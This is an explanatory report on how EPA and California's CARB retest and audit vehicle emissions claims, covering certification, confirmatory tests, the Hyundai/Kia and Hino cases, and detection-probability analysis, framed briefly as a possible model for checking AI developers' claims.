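# Confirmatory and In-Use Emissions Testing by EPA and California, and What It Offers as a Model for Checking AI Developers' Claims

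## How US regulators check car makers' emissions claims

Car makers in the United States measure the pollution from their own vehicles and report the results to the government, which must approve each group of similar vehicles before the maker can sell them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks these reports for the whole country, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) checks them for cars sold in California. Both agencies retest a small share of new models in their own laboratories, and years later they test cars that ordinary people have been driving.

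Until 1970, federal regulators stopped checking a new model once they had approved it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA inspect cars coming off the assembly line and made manufacturers responsible for emissions through years of use, provided owners maintained their cars. According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, from TransportPolicy's online guide to transport rules, the US programme is the most comprehensive of any country's.

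People concerned with artificial intelligence look at this system because AI developers, like car makers, test their own products and publish the results, and governments are still deciding how to check those results. Car regulators have spent half a century working out which few results to retest, when to retest them, and how to respond to a failure.

### What the limits cover

Most of the regulated pollutants come from burning fuel. Nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, and particulate matter, roughly soot, lodges in the lungs. The federal rules, in eCFR's *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, also cover formaldehyde and the fuel vapour that escapes from a parked car or at the pump. Mobile sources such as vehicles, ships and aircraft produced 55 per cent of the country's nitrogen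 oxides and half of its carbon monoxide in 2014, according to *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

Regulators limit exhaust by mass per mile. For model year 2026, the main federal figure is 30 milligrams per mile for the combined total of nitrogen oxides and non-methane organic gases (the modern measure of hydrocarbons). A car emitting exactly this amount would release 4.5 kilograms of these pollutants over 150,000 miles.

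The figure of 30 is an average over everything a manufacturer sells, and an individual car may exceed it. The maker assigns each group of vehicles to a "bin", a set of limits with a fixed ceiling for the two pollutants combined: 0, 20, 30, 50, 70, 125 or 160 milligrams per mile. Suppose 60 per cent of a company's sales are in the 30 bin, 20 per cent are in the 50 bin and 20 per cent are electric cars, which count as zero. The average, weighted by sales, is 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 28, so the company complies. When a regulator retests a car, it checks the result against the limit the maker chose for that group, so a car that emits 45 milligrams per mile passes if it is in the 50 bin but fails if it is in the 30 bin. Particulate emissions are not averaged, and each car has to stay under 3 milligrams per mile on the main test.

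These limits belong to the "Tier 3" standards, which EPA adopted in 2014. Under the stricter Tier 4 standards of 2024, the fleet average for vehicles of up to 6,000 pounds falls to 25 milligrams in model year 2027 and to 15 by 2032. The particulate limit drops to 0.5, at first for only a fifth of those vehicles. In May 2026, EPA's *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026) proposed keeping Tier 3 for two more model years and starting Tier 4 in 2029. Unless EPA finalizes the proposal, Tier 4 is the law for model year 2027. EPA rescinded its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 but did not change the pollutant limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets a separate federal standard for fuel economy. Its head signed the latest revision, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), in September.

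### Half an hour on rollers

A car's emissions readings would differ from day to day on a public road because traffic, hills and weather vary. Laboratories therefore test the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers turned by the car's wheels and connected to an electric motor that supplies the resistance of a real road. They collect the exhaust in bags and use a gas analyser to measure how much of each pollutant the bags hold. Dividing each pollutant's mass by the distance driven gives its emissions in grams per mile.

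The driver has to follow a standard test cycle, a published schedule of speeds and conditions. The oldest federal cycle, the Federal Test Procedure, has been in use since 1972. It imitates city driving, including engine starts, and lasts 1,874 seconds (about 31 minutes). The regulations set how quickly the car must speed up and slow down throughout.

City driving in mild weather leaves a good deal out, and EPA has since added four more cycles:

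- The Highway Fuel Economy Test imitates rural driving, at an average of 48 miles per hour and a maximum of 60. Its main use is measuring fuel economy.
- The Air Conditioning Supplemental Federal Test Procedure simulates a day of 95 degrees Fahrenheit with the air conditioner running.
- The Aggressive Driving Supplemental Federal Test Procedure has high speeds and hard acceleration.
- The Cold Temperature Federal Test Procedure repeats the city schedule at 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

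Manufacturers have to show that their vehicles meet the exhaust standards under all the required driving cycles. Every laboratory follows the same schedule for each cycle, so EPA can repeat a maker's test and compare the two results directly. But the maker also knows in advance exactly how EPA will drive the car. Volkswagen exploited this until 2015 with a "defeat device", in its case software that recognised the test and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time.

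### Manufacturers, EPA and California

Regulators approve vehicles by test group, a set of vehicles similar enough in engine and emission controls for the maker to certify them together. Vehicles in a test group share features such as engine size and the number and arrangement of cylinders, and they fall under the same standards. A test group may include several models, and a model may be sold with engines from different test groups.

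A manufacturer may not sell the group in the United States without EPA's approval, called a certificate of conformity, and it needs a new certificate every year. In slides on the programme, Blubaugh, an EPA official, put the total at about 600 certificates for 36 manufacturers of light-duty vehicles, the class that includes cars and most pickup trucks.

A certified vehicle must meet the standards throughout its useful life, not only when new. The regulations set that life at up to 120,000 miles under older standards and 150,000 under those that EPA phased in from 2017. Some requirements also have a limit in years, and the useful life then ends at whichever limit comes first. The maker's obligation under the standards ends with the useful life, even if the owner drives the car for much longer.

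*A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) describes compliance as a burden that regulators and manufacturers share very unequally. Manufacturers run most of the tests, both on new designs and on customers' cars. They also report defects and pay fees towards the government's costs. The agencies can therefore supervise and use their limited laboratory time for the cases that worry them most. Inside EPA, one division picks the vehicles and interprets the results, while another runs the laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where most federal testing takes place.

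The agencies can also refuse or revoke a certificate, order a recall and seek fines. He and Jin think the power to withhold approval is especially useful in negotiation, which makes sense because a company with a finished factory can't sell its cars without a certificate.

California has its own programme because it began regulating cars before the federal government did. *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* (Reichmuth, 2026) dates the state's fight against vehicle pollution back 60 years. When Congress later barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, it let California ask EPA for a waiver. That arrangement is now in dispute. In June 2026, EPA sent Congress more of California's waivers for possible reversal (Guillén, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*, 2026).

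To sell cars in California, a maker needs an Executive Order from CARB, the state's equivalent of the certificate. In practice the two programmes overlap a great deal. He and Jin credit CARB with pioneering many parts of the system that EPA later adopted. The agencies still divide some of the paperwork, with manufacturers sending reports on emission-related warranty claims to CARB and reports on defects and voluntary recalls to EPA.

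### One test group from prototype to 120,000 miles

A hypothetical company plans to put the same 2.0-litre, four-cylinder engine into a sedan and a small SUV. The two models share emission controls, so they form one test group, which the company assigns to the 30 bin.

The company itself does the first tests. It must pick the version within the group that it expects to pollute most, which here is probably the heavier SUV, and put a prototype through the standard test cycles. Because a new car's emissions are a poor guide to what it will emit when old, the company also runs durability tests to work out a deterioration factor, an estimate of how much emissions will rise with age. If the fresh prototype emits 21 milligrams per mile and the company expects wear to add 6, the figure that counts is 27.

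The company then applies for its certificate. Along with the test data, it must disclose every auxiliary emission control device (AECD), meaning any element of the design, including software, that senses operating conditions such as temperature or speed and changes how the emission controls work. EPA staff review the application and may test the prototype themselves. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Confirmatory certification testing* lets EPA require the company to deliver the vehicle to a place the agency chooses, or have the test done at the company's own facility with equipment EPA specifies. Most applications are approved without a retest, but EPA selects some vehicles at random and others because something about them warrants a closer look.

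Once EPA issues the certificate and CARB issues its Executive Order, the factory starts production. EPA can then order a selective enforcement audit, in which the company has to test cars straight from the assembly line, at its own expense and without prior notice. The agency introduced these audits in the mid-1970s, after finding that some makers' production cars polluted more than the prototypes they had certified. Manufacturers responded by testing far more of their own output, and by the mid-1980s failures were rare. TransportPolicy, many of whose figures date from 2007 and 2008, reports that EPA had by then gone years without auditing a passenger car this way, although it keeps the power to do so.

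The company has to test some of the cars again under the in-use verification programme (IUVP), first at about 10,000 miles and then at about 50,000. These must be customers' cars, outside the control of the maker and its dealers. The company usually tests one to five cars per test group and reports every result to EPA. If at least half the cars fail and their average emissions exceed 1.3 times the limit, it must start a larger and stricter round of tests, the in-use confirmatory programme (IUCP).

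EPA also runs its own in-use surveillance, borrowing a few cars from private owners and testing them on the rollers in Ann Arbor. According to TransportPolicy, the agency typically recruits three to five cars per test group, two or three years old, from the area around the laboratory. The age range is now wider, usually one to seven years, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*. EPA may never test the imaginary company's cars, since it samples only some test groups. If it does and the results are bad, it will first try to agree on a remedy with the company, such as a voluntary recall or a longer warranty. If the company declines, EPA moves to the in-use confirmatory phase, in which it usually tests ten more cars under much tighter rules about their condition.

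Regulators also get information without EPA or the company running a full test. Some states require cars to pass a regular emissions inspection before the owner can renew the registration. Onboard diagnostics monitor the car's emission controls for faults. A company must report an emission-related defect if it turns up in 25 or more vehicles of the same model year. EPA uses the inspection data and defect reports to decide which cars to borrow for testing.

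Under the older definition of useful life, emissions standards stop applying to a car at 120,000 miles. For model year 2026 cars, they often apply until 150,000 miles.

### Three procedures with the word "confirmatory" in their names

The word "confirmatory" has had three different meanings so far in this history. The official names are similar enough to warrant a side-by-side comparison.

| | Pre-sale confirmatory test | In-use confirmatory phase | In-use confirmatory programme (IUCP) |
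|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | EPA or CARB | EPA | The manufacturer |
| Which cars | The manufacturer's own test vehicle | Usually ten well-maintained cars from private owners | Customers' cars, under similarly strict rules |
| What starts it | Random choice, or a reason for closer scrutiny | Bad surveillance results that the maker declines to remedy | IUVP results above the set thresholds |
| What failure can lead to | No certificate | A recall that EPA orders | A recall |

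In the pre-sale test, EPA checks the maker's reported emissions figure by repeating the measurement on a vehicle the maker prepared, and sees whether the vehicle meets the standard. Because the vehicle has not yet been sold, the maker cannot blame a failure on an owner's poor maintenance.

The in-use confirmatory phase has to support the much stronger claim that a substantial number of cars already on the road exceed the limits because of a fault in the product. A manufacturer can fairly object that a neglected car's emissions don't show that its design is flawed. This is why EPA carefully screens the cars for proper maintenance and use, and does not normally issue an order based only on a few bad surveillance results.

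The IUCP applies much the same rigor to tests that the manufacturer runs and pays for. Testing starts automatically when the manufacturer's own IUVP data cross the thresholds, even if EPA has not borrowed any cars from that test group.

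## Retesting before a model may be sold

Section 86.1835-01 of the federal regulations (available on eCFR) sets the rules for pre-sale confirmatory tests of cars and light trucks. The rules settle in advance what a company and an agency would otherwise argue about, especially whose test result counts and how many attempts a car gets.

### From the application to the official result

Before any EPA retest, the manufacturer drives its test vehicle for at least 1,000 miles so that the emissions settle, runs the standard test cycles and submits the results. If it runs the same test several times, only the last run counts. A company can therefore stop after a good run and report that result, which gives EPA one reason to repeat the measurement.

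EPA may then call in one or more of the manufacturer's test vehicles, usually to Ann Arbor, or test them at the manufacturer's own laboratory. Before the test, EPA may move any setting that an owner or mechanic can easily change to any point in its physical range, because cars on the road will have such settings. A setting is exempt if the manufacturer shows that changing it takes more than half an hour or costs more than $20 in 1978 dollars. Everything else must be within the factory's normal tolerances. If something is not, the manufacturer must explain the correction in an engineering report, and EPA decides whether the vehicle can still serve as the test vehicle.

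Once EPA has run a valid test, its result becomes official and the manufacturer's figure no longer counts towards compliance, even if the two are almost the same. If EPA does not retest, the manufacturer's figure is official.

EPA adds the deterioration factor to the official result, and the total must be at or below the standard. Every test vehicle in a test group must pass before EPA can certify the group.

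A vehicle that EPA doesn't retest may still need a second test. The manufacturer must run a confirmatory test at its own facility if that version of the vehicle has failed an emission standard before, or if the original result was above a percentage of the standard that EPA sets for each model year. The manufacturer has to submit its original data before it runs the second test, so it can't wait for both results and send in the better one.

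### When the two laboratories disagree

The imaginary company from the previous section measured 21 milligrams per mile on its prototype and expected wear to add 6. The total of 27 was under the 30 bin's limit. Suppose EPA tests the same prototype and measures 26. With the same 6 for wear, the total is 32, so the vehicle fails.

The company may ask for a retest. It can first correct any setting that was wrong during the first run, and EPA may allow other maintenance or repairs, but the work has to happen where and how EPA prescribes. EPA then tests the vehicle again, and this second result is the official one, not the company's original 21. If the second result is 23, the total is 29 and the vehicle passes.

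If the second result is 25, the total is 31, and the company cannot certify the group in the 30 bin. It can change the design or move the group to the 50 bin, where 31 is within the limit. But moving the group raises the fleet average, which has to stay at or below 30. If the group makes up a tenth of the company's sales, the average rises by 2 milligrams per mile, so the company can make the move only if its average was 28 or lower beforehand.

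The right to a retest slightly favours the manufacturer, because results vary between runs of the same car and a car that passes the first test does not have to take a second. A borderline car with an even chance of passing each test has a 75 per cent chance of passing at least one of two. The rule therefore lets through some vehicles that are a little too dirty, in return for rarely blocking a good one because of a single bad measurement.

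Fuel economy has its own rule because buyers compare cars on differences of a few miles per gallon. When a manufacturer runs the confirmatory test itself and the result differs from its original by 3 per cent or more, it must either repeat the city or highway test or accept the lower result as official. Suppose the original result was 40 miles per gallon and the confirmatory test gives 38.6, which is 3.5 per cent lower. The company can accept 38.6 or test again. If the next run gives 39.5, no further test is needed, because that is within 3 per cent of the original. If it gives 37.2, which differs by at least 3 per cent from both earlier results, the company must either test once more or accept 37.2, the lowest of the three. A company can always end the process by accepting its lowest result, so it gains little from disputing small differences. A separate section of the regulations, 600.008,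 covers fuel economy when EPA runs the test.

Some disagreements point to a problem with the manufacturer's laboratory. If EPA finds that a manufacturer's equipment or procedures do not give results that correlate with its own, it stops accepting that manufacturer's data for certification until the cause is known, and the manufacturer has to show that its data are valid. EPA can also refuse individual results that it reasonably believes are inaccurate, pending a retest or more information.

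### The power to withhold a certificate

Before a model goes on sale, the company has to show that it complies with emissions limits, and one test vehicle over the limit is enough to hold up the whole test group. After the sale, EPA has the burden of proof if it wants to order a recall.

Delay also costs the company far more than it costs the government. A manufacturer that plans to sell 100,000 cars a year at $30,000 each misses out on about $58 million in sales for every week it waits. Arguing for months over a few milligrams makes little commercial sense when the company could settle the matter with a repair, a software change or a less demanding bin.

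A finding that a company's laboratory does not correlate with EPA's is even more threatening, because it affects every application that relies on the same equipment. By Blubaugh's figures, the average company needs about 17 certificates a year, so it has a reason to keep its laboratory in line with EPA's even for models that EPA never retests.

The regulation allows EPA to issue a conditional certificate when testing is unfinished, because refusing a certificate for that reason alone would be drastic. The company can then start selling while the confirmatory test goes ahead quickly. If the vehicles fail the standards, EPA can suspend the certificate, and the company must immediately stop putting them on the market, though it may ask for a hearing. By building cars under a conditional certificate, the company also agrees to recall any that EPA finds non-compliant and repair them at its own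 expense, so EPA does not have to make its usual case for recalling cars already in use.

### What a matching result proves

Suppose EPA had measured 21 milligrams per mile, as the company did. The match would be good evidence that this vehicle, set up this way, emits that amount on this cycle, and that the company's laboratory measures properly. But an application contains much more than test data.

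The test vehicle is a prototype or close to one. A certificate covers only production cars that match the application in all material respects, and testing a prototype can't show whether the factory is building such cars. EPA can check by requiring the manufacturer to provide a reasonable number of production vehicles that EPA selects.

The result also depends on information that the manufacturer supplies, such as the deterioration factor, which accounts for wear. For example, if both laboratories measure 21 and the company adds 6 for wear, the total is 27. If the honest figure for wear were 12, the total would be 33 and the group would fail. EPA's retest would not reveal this error, because it replaces only the measured 21 and still uses the company's figure for wear.

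The test vehicle's weight depends partly on the manufacturer's forecast of what buyers will choose. An optional item's full weight counts if the manufacturer expects more than 33 per cent of that line of cars to have it. Otherwise its weight is left out, unless the item is standard equipment on the vehicle. The manufacturer also supplies the list of auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs), and a car with an undisclosed defeat device can give the same clean result in the manufacturer's laboratory and the regulator's, as Volkswagen's cars did.

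If the company and EPA both use the same false input, their results will agree, which will make the false claim look better supported than it is. A retest can expose an invented test result if it is far enough from the truth, but it can expose a false input only if EPA measures that input independently. Hyundai and Kia supplied a false input, perhaps by accident, and Hino falsified both inputs and results.

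### Hyundai, Kia and the resistance of the road

To make the rollers imitate a real road, the laboratory needs to know how much resistance the car would meet at each speed. Engineers usually describe this resistance with the formula F = A + Bv + Cv², where F is the force holding the car back, v is its speed, and A, B and C are constants for that car. A mostly reflects tyre friction, and C mostly reflects air resistance, so C matters a lot on the highway.

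Manufacturers find the constants with a coastdown test. A driver takes the car to high speed on a flat, straight track, shifts into neutral and lets it roll while instruments record how quickly it slows. The force slowing the car is its mass multiplied by its rate of deceleration. If a 1,500-kilogram car takes 6 seconds to slow from 62 to 58 miles per hour, the force at around 60 is about 447 newtons. If the company reports 6.6 seconds, the calculated force is 406 newtons, 9 per cent less. The rollers then resist too weakly, the engine does less work, and the car appears to use less fuel than it does on the road. When EPA sets its rollers with the company's constants, it gets the same falsely low figure.

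Coastdown results vary with wind, temperature, the track surface and the condition of the tyres. A company therefore has a reason to repeat the test many times and average the results, though an unscrupulous one could instead choose the results that favour it.

EPA announced in November 2012 that Hyundai and Kia would lower the advertised fuel economy of most of their 2012 and 2013 models. Most of the corrections were one or two miles per gallon, but the highway figure for one version of the Kia Soul fell by six. Consumers had complained to EPA about Hyundai's mileage claims. EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory had also tested a 2012 Hyundai Elantra, in an audit programme that included other manufacturers' cars, and got results that differed from the information Hyundai had supplied. EPA then widened the investigation to other Hyundai and Kia models and to their coastdown data.

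A government retest was therefore central to the case, but it was not the routine check before certification. The Elantra and many of the other affected models were already on sale when EPA announced the corrections. The case supports testing production cars as well as prototypes, and checking the coastdown figures separately from the exhaust and fuel measurements that depend on them.

The companies attributed the error to procedural mistakes at their testing operation in South Korea. But when the government settled the case in November 2014, it alleged that Hyundai and Kia had chosen favourable results from a large number of tests instead of averaging them. The two explanations are fairly similar in practice, because discarding inconvenient runs can become routine without anyone inventing a number. The companies paid a $100 million civil penalty for about 1.2 million vehicles. They also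 gave up 4.75 million greenhouse gas credits, which the government valued at more than $200 million, because understating a car's fuel consumption also understates its carbon dioxide emissions. They agreed to spend about $50 million on measures to prevent a recurrence, including an independent group to oversee their certification tests and further audits of their own cars.

### Hino's invented engine data

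Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary, makes trucks and diesel engines. EPA certifies heavy engines under rules parallel to those for cars, but by engine family instead of test group. Between 2010 and 2019, Hino applied for certificates for more than 50 engine families. According to EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*, Hino regularly altered test data, ran tests improperly or made up results without running the required test. This affected about 105,000 highway engines and 5,700 engines for off-road machines.

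Hino pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in March 2025. The charges listed in the Department of Justice's *Hino Motors Ltd* (2025) also included failing to perform durability tests, falsifying information about the onboard diagnostic monitors and failing to disclose auxiliary emission control devices. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, Hino accepted the factual allegations as true, so the fraud is no longer in dispute.

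Accounts differ on how it came to light. EPA credits its own confirmatory testing of Hino's engines. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Hino Settlement Frequently Asked Questions*, CARB staff first found inconsistencies in the emissions data while reviewing Hino's applications, then investigated with EPA. In a 2022 statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Toyota's Hino Motors Confesses to Diesel Emissions Cheating [UPDATED]* (2022), Hino said that it had identified potential problems internally, started an investigation under outside lawyers and reported to the regulators before the Justice Department began its own inquiry. CBT News, a trade publication, dates the company's disclosure to 2019.

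The two agencies' accounts are easy to reconcile, because a reviewer who notices odd figures in an application has good reason to ask for the engine and test whether the figures are real. Hino's account is harder to reconcile with theirs. The plea agreement takes two points off the company's culpability score for cooperating and accepting responsibility, but none for reporting itself. Federal sentencing guidelines take off five points if a company promptly reports an offence before a government investigation is imminent, which would have halved the recommended fine. Hino may well have found problems on its own, but the missing credit suggests that it started looking, or at least reporting, after regulators had begun asking questions.

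A government retest therefore probably helped to expose Hino, as EPA explicitly states, but only after Hino had spent most of a decade obtaining certificates with false data for one engine family after another. Either EPA had not retested those engines, or it had and saw nothing alarming. The second is possible because an engine can perform acceptably in a retest even if the data submitted for it were invented.

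Ordinary retests would have missed some of the other offences, however often they were repeated. Testing a new engine does not show whether anyone ran the durability test behind its deterioration factor, and a standard test cycle does not reliably detect hidden software. The California Air Resources Board's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Legal and Equitable Relief* (2025) alleges that Hino's undisclosed devices made nitrogen oxide emissions much higher in certain kinds of real driving than in the official tests. According to the Board, Hino also changed engines after certification without reporting it, which a test of the original engine could not have shown.

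EPA responded in January 2025 by voiding the certificates, which it called its largest action of this kind. The law treats a voided certificate as if EPA had never granted it, so every engine sold under it becomes illegal, including those that might have passed a test. EPA can void a certificate when a manufacturer intentionally submits false or incomplete information, and it does not have to show that each engine pollutes too much.

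Hino agreed to a criminal fine of $521.76 million and a civil penalty of $525 million, and it may not import its diesel engines into the United States during its five years of probation. The recommended criminal fine under sentencing guidelines was at least $1.3 billion, but the government accepted less because the company could not pay that much. According to the plea agreement, Hino had gained about $1.09 billion from the scheme.

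Voiding the certificates could not undo the pollution the engines had caused. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Revised Consent Decree* (2025) records that no practical repair exists for the 2010 to 2016 highway engines, because any modification would be too likely to fail. Many of the engines were also at or near the end of their useful life. Hino has to propose a recall only for the 2017 to 2019 highway engines, and must modify at least 85 per cent of the eligible ones within three years of the recall's approval. To offset the rest of the pollution outside California, it is paying to replace or improve old locomotive and marine engines, which should prevent at least 41,941 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions.

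## How vehicles are chosen for testing

Hino's fraud may have lasted so long partly because EPA had not picked its engines for a retest. How the agency chooses what to test determines which faults it can find and which companies have reason to worry.

EPA selects vehicles for testing either at random or by targeting, both before and after sale. In random selection, every test group is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its record. In targeted selection, staff choose a group because something about it worries or interests them. EPA can also combine the two methods. For in-use surveillance, staff choose the type of car, and a contractor then writes to owners picked at random from Michigan's registration records (EPA, 2021).

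### What random and targeted tests are good for

Suppose manufacturers certify 300 test groups in a year, 18 of them have a fault, and EPA can afford to test 50. If it picks at random, it will test three faulty groups on average. Now suppose 60 of the 300 show some warning sign, and 12 of these are faulty. If EPA picks its 50 from these 60, it will test ten faulty groups on average, more than three times as many for the same money.

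The other six faulty groups show no warning sign, so a purely targeted programme would never test them. A company that knew the signs could also avoid them and be sure of escaping a test. If EPA used 40 tests on suspicious groups and ten on groups drawn at random from the remaining 240, it would find eight faulty groups among the suspicious ones and, on average, 0.25 among the rest. It would find nearly two fewer faulty groups a year than with targeting alone, but no company could rule out a test.

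Random tests also let EPA estimate how common faults are across all new cars, which targeted tests cannot do because they focus on the cars most likely to have faults. With so few tests, the estimate is rough. In the example, a random sample of 50 could easily contain one faulty group or five, which would suggest a failure rate of 2 per cent or 10 per cent when the true rate is 6 per cent.

EPA's published failure rates do not answer this question because they combine random and targeted tests and include retests of the same car. According to EPA's report on 2008, 18 per cent of its confirmatory runs on the Federal Test Procedure, the main city cycle, failed for model year 2007 and 14 per cent for 2008. Many of the cars that failed passed the second time, and others had a problem that made them unrepresentative of production. Eight failures for 2007, according to EPA's *Vehicle and Engine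 Compliance Activities*, and three for 2008 led the maker to change the vehicle's calibration, the settings that govern how the engine and emission controls run.

### What draws EPA's attention

EPA's reports and He and Jin's history describe a mixture of signals that can lead staff to pick a group:

- New technology, because staff have little experience of how it performs and ages.
- A thin margin below the limit, which leaves little room for wear or for differences between cars.
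- Past failures, either in certification or in the tests that manufacturers run on customers' cars.
- Defect and warranty reports. In 2008, makers sent EPA 211 defect reports covering more than 19 million vehicles, so staff have far more leads than they can follow.
- State inspection data, which led to a Chrysler recall in 1978. These inspections miss most faults in modern cars. One common test in California allowed 0.8 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, about 44 times the 0.018 grams to which makers were certifying many new cars.
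- Sales volume, because a fault in a group of 200,000 cars does more harm than the same fault in a group of 2,000.

Independent research and complaints from drivers and mechanics can also prompt a test. In the 1990s an engine manufacturer tipped off EPA about its competitors' trucks. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that EPA's database records why staff chose each vehicle for a pre-sale test, with entries such as "random audit", "new engine/technology" and "emissions failure".

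Engineers have found some useful clues by reading applications closely. One of CARB's earliest recalls began when its staff noticed an unusually complex carburettor. Staff became suspicious of Toyota because the company's description of its system for detecting fuel vapour leaks was much simpler than other makers'. CARB found state employees who owned Toyotas, punched a 0.04-inch hole in each car's vapour system and drove the cars. The onboard diagnostics did not detect the leak. A ranking by sales or past test results would probably not have singled out either design.

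Manufacturers supply many of these signals themselves, so the signals are less useful for catching a dishonest company. A company that invents its test results can make them fall well within the emission limits. It can also report defects late. Mercedes-Benz and its parent company did this with three emission defects and paid a $1.2 million penalty in 2006.

State inspections and remote sensing do not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. Remote sensing uses roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing cars. EPA had used these sources only occasionally, because they produced a lot of data of unknown quality. Yet Colorado's remote sensing data turned out to contain anomalies in Volkswagen's emissions from before the study that first alerted EPA. The Inspector General recommended regular reports from these sources and recorded that change as complete in April 2018.

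EPA staff weigh all these signals using professional judgement. When the Inspector General asked why they had no formal risk assessment, they answered that risks change quickly, that they had no time to write one and that they already discussed risks often. But EPA agreed to produce one by the end of 2019, with each risk linked to a specific check. A written assessment makes it easier to notice a risk that nobody is covering, but only if whoever writes it thinks of that risk.

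### Why makers aim well below the limit

Makers typically certify new cars at a third to a half of the limit, according to He and Jin, which in the 30 bin would be 10 to 15 milligrams per mile. The imaginary company from the earlier sections certified its car at 27, or 90 per cent of the limit. Such a thin margin is unusual, so the car would be a natural choice for a targeted retest.

He and Jin attribute the gap to wear. The deterioration factor should already account for wear, but the maker may have set it too low, and cars from the same assembly line differ. If old cars in a group commonly emit 4 milligrams more or less than the group's average, many cars in a group averaging 27 milligrams would exceed the limit of 30. In a group averaging 13, a car would have to emit more than twice the average to fail.

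A recall can cost a company millions of dollars and damage its reputation, so keeping emissions well below the standard is often worth the expense. It also reduces the chance that an unlucky measurement in EPA's laboratory will delay a certificate.

Wide margins also make spot-checks more informative. If a company reports 13 and EPA measures 14, the car clearly passes. If EPA measures 28, the car still passes, but the gap between the two figures is a strong reason to investigate the company's laboratory.

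### How much EPA covers

EPA retests 10 to 15 per cent of the vehicles that manufacturers test for certification, according to its *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a filing from around 2020. EPA's computer system notifies staff whenever a manufacturer submits a result, and they decide whether to run a confirmatory test. The rate for 2007 was 15 per cent of test groups, so the share retested before sale seems to have changed little. The Inspector General found in 2018 that California's regulator, CARB, tests some cars in use but relies on EPA for confirmatory tests during certification.

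The overall retest rate is 10 to 15 per cent of tests, but a design that barely changes can face lower odds in a given year. EPA lets the manufacturer carry over the design's old data to the next model year, so the company has no new result to submit and EPA has less occasion to run a check.

EPA counts its tests of cars already sold by test class, a set of cars with very similar emission characteristics that roughly corresponds to a test group. It tested 47 classes in 2007, between 45 and 50 in each of the next four years, 33 in 2012 and 25 in 2013. Manufacturers had certified 427 test groups for model year 2007, so the 47 classes were equal to about 11 per cent of the number of new groups in a year.

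More recent figures are for cars instead of classes. EPA ran surveillance tests on 125 cars in fiscal year 2016 and 119 in 2018, plus 14 and 8 in the stricter confirmatory phase. At three to five cars per class, 119 cars would cover 24 to 39 classes, fewer than in 2007. Newer totals are hard to find. In March 2025, the latest report listed on EPA's *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* was from April 2019 and covers model years 2014 to 2017.

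For heavy trucks, EPA relies mainly on tests that it orders manufacturers to run, and it limits how many it can order. Over any four years, it selects no more engine families than a maker certifies in an average year, according to Hamady and Duncan (2019). A maker that certifies eight families a year would therefore face at most eight selections in four years, or an average of a quarter of its families per year. EPA and CARB staff choose the families together and can consider a maker's margins, technology, record and use of emission credits, which let it offset a dirtier engine with a cleaner one.

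### The chance of catching a fault

These shares can be turned into a chance of detection. Let s be the chance that EPA selects a faulty group in a given year, and d the chance that the test then reveals the fault. The chance of catching it that year is s × d, and the chance of missing it is 1 − s·d. If the same odds apply for n years, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − s·d)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

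1 − (1 − s·d)^n

Suppose EPA tests 50 of 300 groups every year for seven years, so s is one in six. If a test always reveals the fault, d is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72 per cent. If a test reveals it one time in ten, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If the test cannot reveal it at all, the chance is zero, no matter how many cars EPA tests.

EPA's actual coverage gives lower figures. The table below shows the chance of detection over seven years. The last row assumes that 2013 had as many test groups as 2007.

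| Groups tested each year | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 300 (round figures) | 72% | 46% | 11% | 0% |
| 47 of 427 (2007) | 56% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 25 of 427 (2013 coverage) | 34% | 19% | 4% | 0% |

The formula applies to a design that a maker sells almost unchanged for seven model years, so EPA has a new group with that design to draw each year. A faulty group sold for only one model year is much more likely to escape detection. If EPA spread its 50 yearly picks evenly over cars from seven model years, it would be choosing from 2,100 groups. Even with a perfect test, it would have only about a 16 per cent chance of catching a particular faulty group over seven years.

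The formula also assumes that what EPA tested last year has no effect on what it tests this year, but in practice staff remember what they have tested. If they avoided repeats, 50 tests a year would cover all 300 groups in six years. If they kept returning to the same half of the groups, the chance of detection over seven years would be 94 per cent in that half and zero in the other, for an average of 47 per cent instead of the 72 per cent the formula gives.

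The outcomes of repeated tests are not independent either, which is a more serious problem. If a standard test cycle misses a car's fault this year, it will probably miss it next year too. Suppose d is 0.1 because the cycle always detects one kind of fault in ten and never detects the other nine. The chance of detection over seven years is then a tenth of 72 per cent, or about 7 per cent, and it can never rise above 10 per cent. More tests of the same type would hardly help, but a different test might catch some of the other nine.

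### When the threat of a test deters cheating

EPA also wants makers to build clean cars because they expect a test, whether or not one happens. Blubaugh (2021), in *EPA vehicle and engine compliance*, calls rigorous enforcement a strong deterrent that complements testing. A company that calculates coldly will not cheat if:

P × F > G

Here P is the chance of being caught, F is the total cost to the company if it is caught, and G is what it gains by cheating. To deter cheating, F has to be at least 1.4 times G if P is 72 per cent, and nine times G if P is 11 per cent. No penalty is large enough if P is zero.

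The maximum civil fine under the Clean Air Act was $45,268 per vehicle in early 2017. With an 11 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is about $5,000 per vehicle, probably more than a company could save by weakening a car's emission controls. But if a test reveals the fault only one time in a hundred, the chance of detection falls to 1.2 per cent and the expected fine to about $525, so a company that saved $600 per car could expect to profit.

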